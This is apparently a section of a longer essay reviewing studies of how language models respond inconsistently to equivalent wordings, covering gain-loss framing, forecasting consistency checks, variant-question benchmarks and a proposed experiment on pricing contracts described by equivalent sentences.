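Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied how answers change when the same action corresponds to "yes" under one phrasing and "no" under another. In their second study, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while the 490 human participants did not.

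A model might answer "no" to both "Should she report her colleague?" and "Should she keep quiet?" These answers conflict if "no" means she shouldn't, but not if it only means she doesn't have to. A general tendency to say "no" would change the model's advice without making either outcome more valuable to it. According to 404 Media, the paper suggests this tendency may come from companies fine-tuning their models to behave well.

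*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' beliefs instead of their preferences. It asked models for the probabilities of future events and checked the answers against ten rules of logic and probability. One rule requires a question and its paraphrase to get the same probability, and another requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. A language model wrote the related questions, and another call to a model checked them.

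To measure violations, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For equivalent sentences p and q, their method gives

−2 × ln(√(P(p) × P(q)) + √((1 − P(p)) × (1 − P(q)))).

This method assumes that prices move as the trader buys and sells, so the earlier prices of $0.70 and $0.50 give a profit of about $0.04, less than at fixed prices. A model fails a check if the profit is at least $0.01, roughly what a trader could make if the model gave equivalent sentences probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent. On two sets of questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 56 and 53 per cent of the paraphrase checks, and 58 and 52 per cent of the negation checks.

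Paleka and colleagues tried to repair such forecasts by asking GPT-4o-mini a related question and adjusting its answers until they agreed. This doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives a question 50 per cent, its paraphrase 60 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70, adjusting each of the first two forecasts against the next gives about 55 and 65, which still differ. Repeating the procedure made the forecasts more consistent with the rules used to adjust them, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency with other rules. A forecaster can also pass both the paraphrase and the negation checks simply by always answering 50 per cent.

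### Gains and losses

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on 240 important decisions, such as whether to start a medical treatment. One version of each question gave the chance that a good outcome would happen, for example 60 per cent, and another gave the chance that it would not, here 40 per cent. Either figure follows from the other by the rules of probability.

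The models could recommend the action, advise against it, or say they were uncertain. Their answers differed between the two versions in 32.4 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. They switched between recommending the action and advising against it in only 0.6 per cent of cases. When the answers differed, the model was most often uncertain when it read about success and advised against the action when it read about failure.

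In a smaller test with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the questions in a conversational style and asked each one three times. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed in 34.3 per cent, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. The conversational style had little effect on how often the two wordings led to different advice.

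Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, studied choices like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They collected 11,519 choices from six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept paraphrases separate from versions that switched between gains and losses. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when it was described as a loss.

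The models could also read up to four cards with more information. One card described what each option would save and another described what it might lose, so a model that chose both saw both wordings. With four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons against the risky option. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83 per cent of the time, which left little room for an increase. A new reason to choose it would therefore tend to have more effect under the loss wording and narrow the gap.

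Counting choices can miss some effects of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. In an edited version of a framing problem, all 1,000 responses favoured the certain option under both wordings. In the original version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the average probability for the risky option by about 34 percentage points.

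### Repeated tries and close variants

Many of these results concern models that are no longer among the best. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

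This drop shouldn't be attributed to wording, because the variants preserve the type of task but can have different answers, so they aren't equivalent sentences. The stricter test also requires 16 correct answers in a row, so a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right would pass only about 61 per cent of the time, even if wording had no effect. The best models did better than this because their errors were concentrated in relatively few questions.

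Kelly and colleagues found that the originals and variants were about equally difficult. When one of the 12 best models got a question wrong in a family of four, it usually got only that one wrong. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Something about that variant must have made it harder, but not necessarily the wording. Across all the models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved errors in visual perception.

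### Telling the model that the sentences are equivalent

When a model treats two equivalent wordings differently, that alone doesn't show whether it missed the equivalence or is responding to the description itself. The obvious test, as with people, is to point out the equivalence and ask again. None of these studies does this while keeping the two wordings separate, and no other published experiment seems to either.

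Zhang and colleagues come closest. They propose two ways of reducing the effect, one of which gives both probabilities in a single standard sentence. This cut the share of changed answers from 34.2 per cent to 6.7 per cent. But it also makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the remaining changes are just variation between answers to the same question. The method is a useful remedy, but it can't show how a model treats two wordings that it recognises as equivalent.

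The other keeps the two wordings and adds an instruction to work out the missing probability and ignore whether the question sounds positive or negative. Answers still changed in 22.8 per cent of cases, well above the random variation. These models can surely subtract 60 from 100, so failing to recognise the equivalence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may not have followed the instruction. They may also have treated the wording as information about the user, because someone who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and giving worried people more cautious advice could be reasonable.

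A better experiment could use the two descriptions of the firm's licence condition, F and G, or longer formulas that the model can't easily compare. The experimenter would ask the model to price a contract that pays $10 if F is true and, in a separate conversation, one that pays $10 if G is true. Repeating each question would show how much the price varies by chance. The experimenter would then add one piece of information at a time to both conversations:

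| Information added | What it suggests if the price difference disappears |
|--|--|
| Both sentences, without saying how they are related | The model had not been considering both |
| A proof that they are equivalent | The model had not recognised the equivalence |
| A statement that a coin toss decided which sentence to use | The model had taken the choice of wording as information |

The instructions shouldn't ask for consistent prices, because the model might then give them without changing how it values the contracts. The experimenter should also ask the model to price the earlier side bet, which pays only if F is true and G is false. If the model prices this bet at zero after reading the proof but still prices the contracts on F and G differently, uncertainty about the logic can't explain the difference.

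Even then, the model may only have a habit of giving higher numbers after certain words, like the tendency to answer "no". The experimenter could test this by offering to exchange one contract for the other for a small fee, while varying the order and labels of the options. If the model consistently paid for the same wording, that would be much better evidence that it values the sentence itself. This test should come before any training that penalises different scores for paraphrases, since that training could remove the difference whatever its cause.
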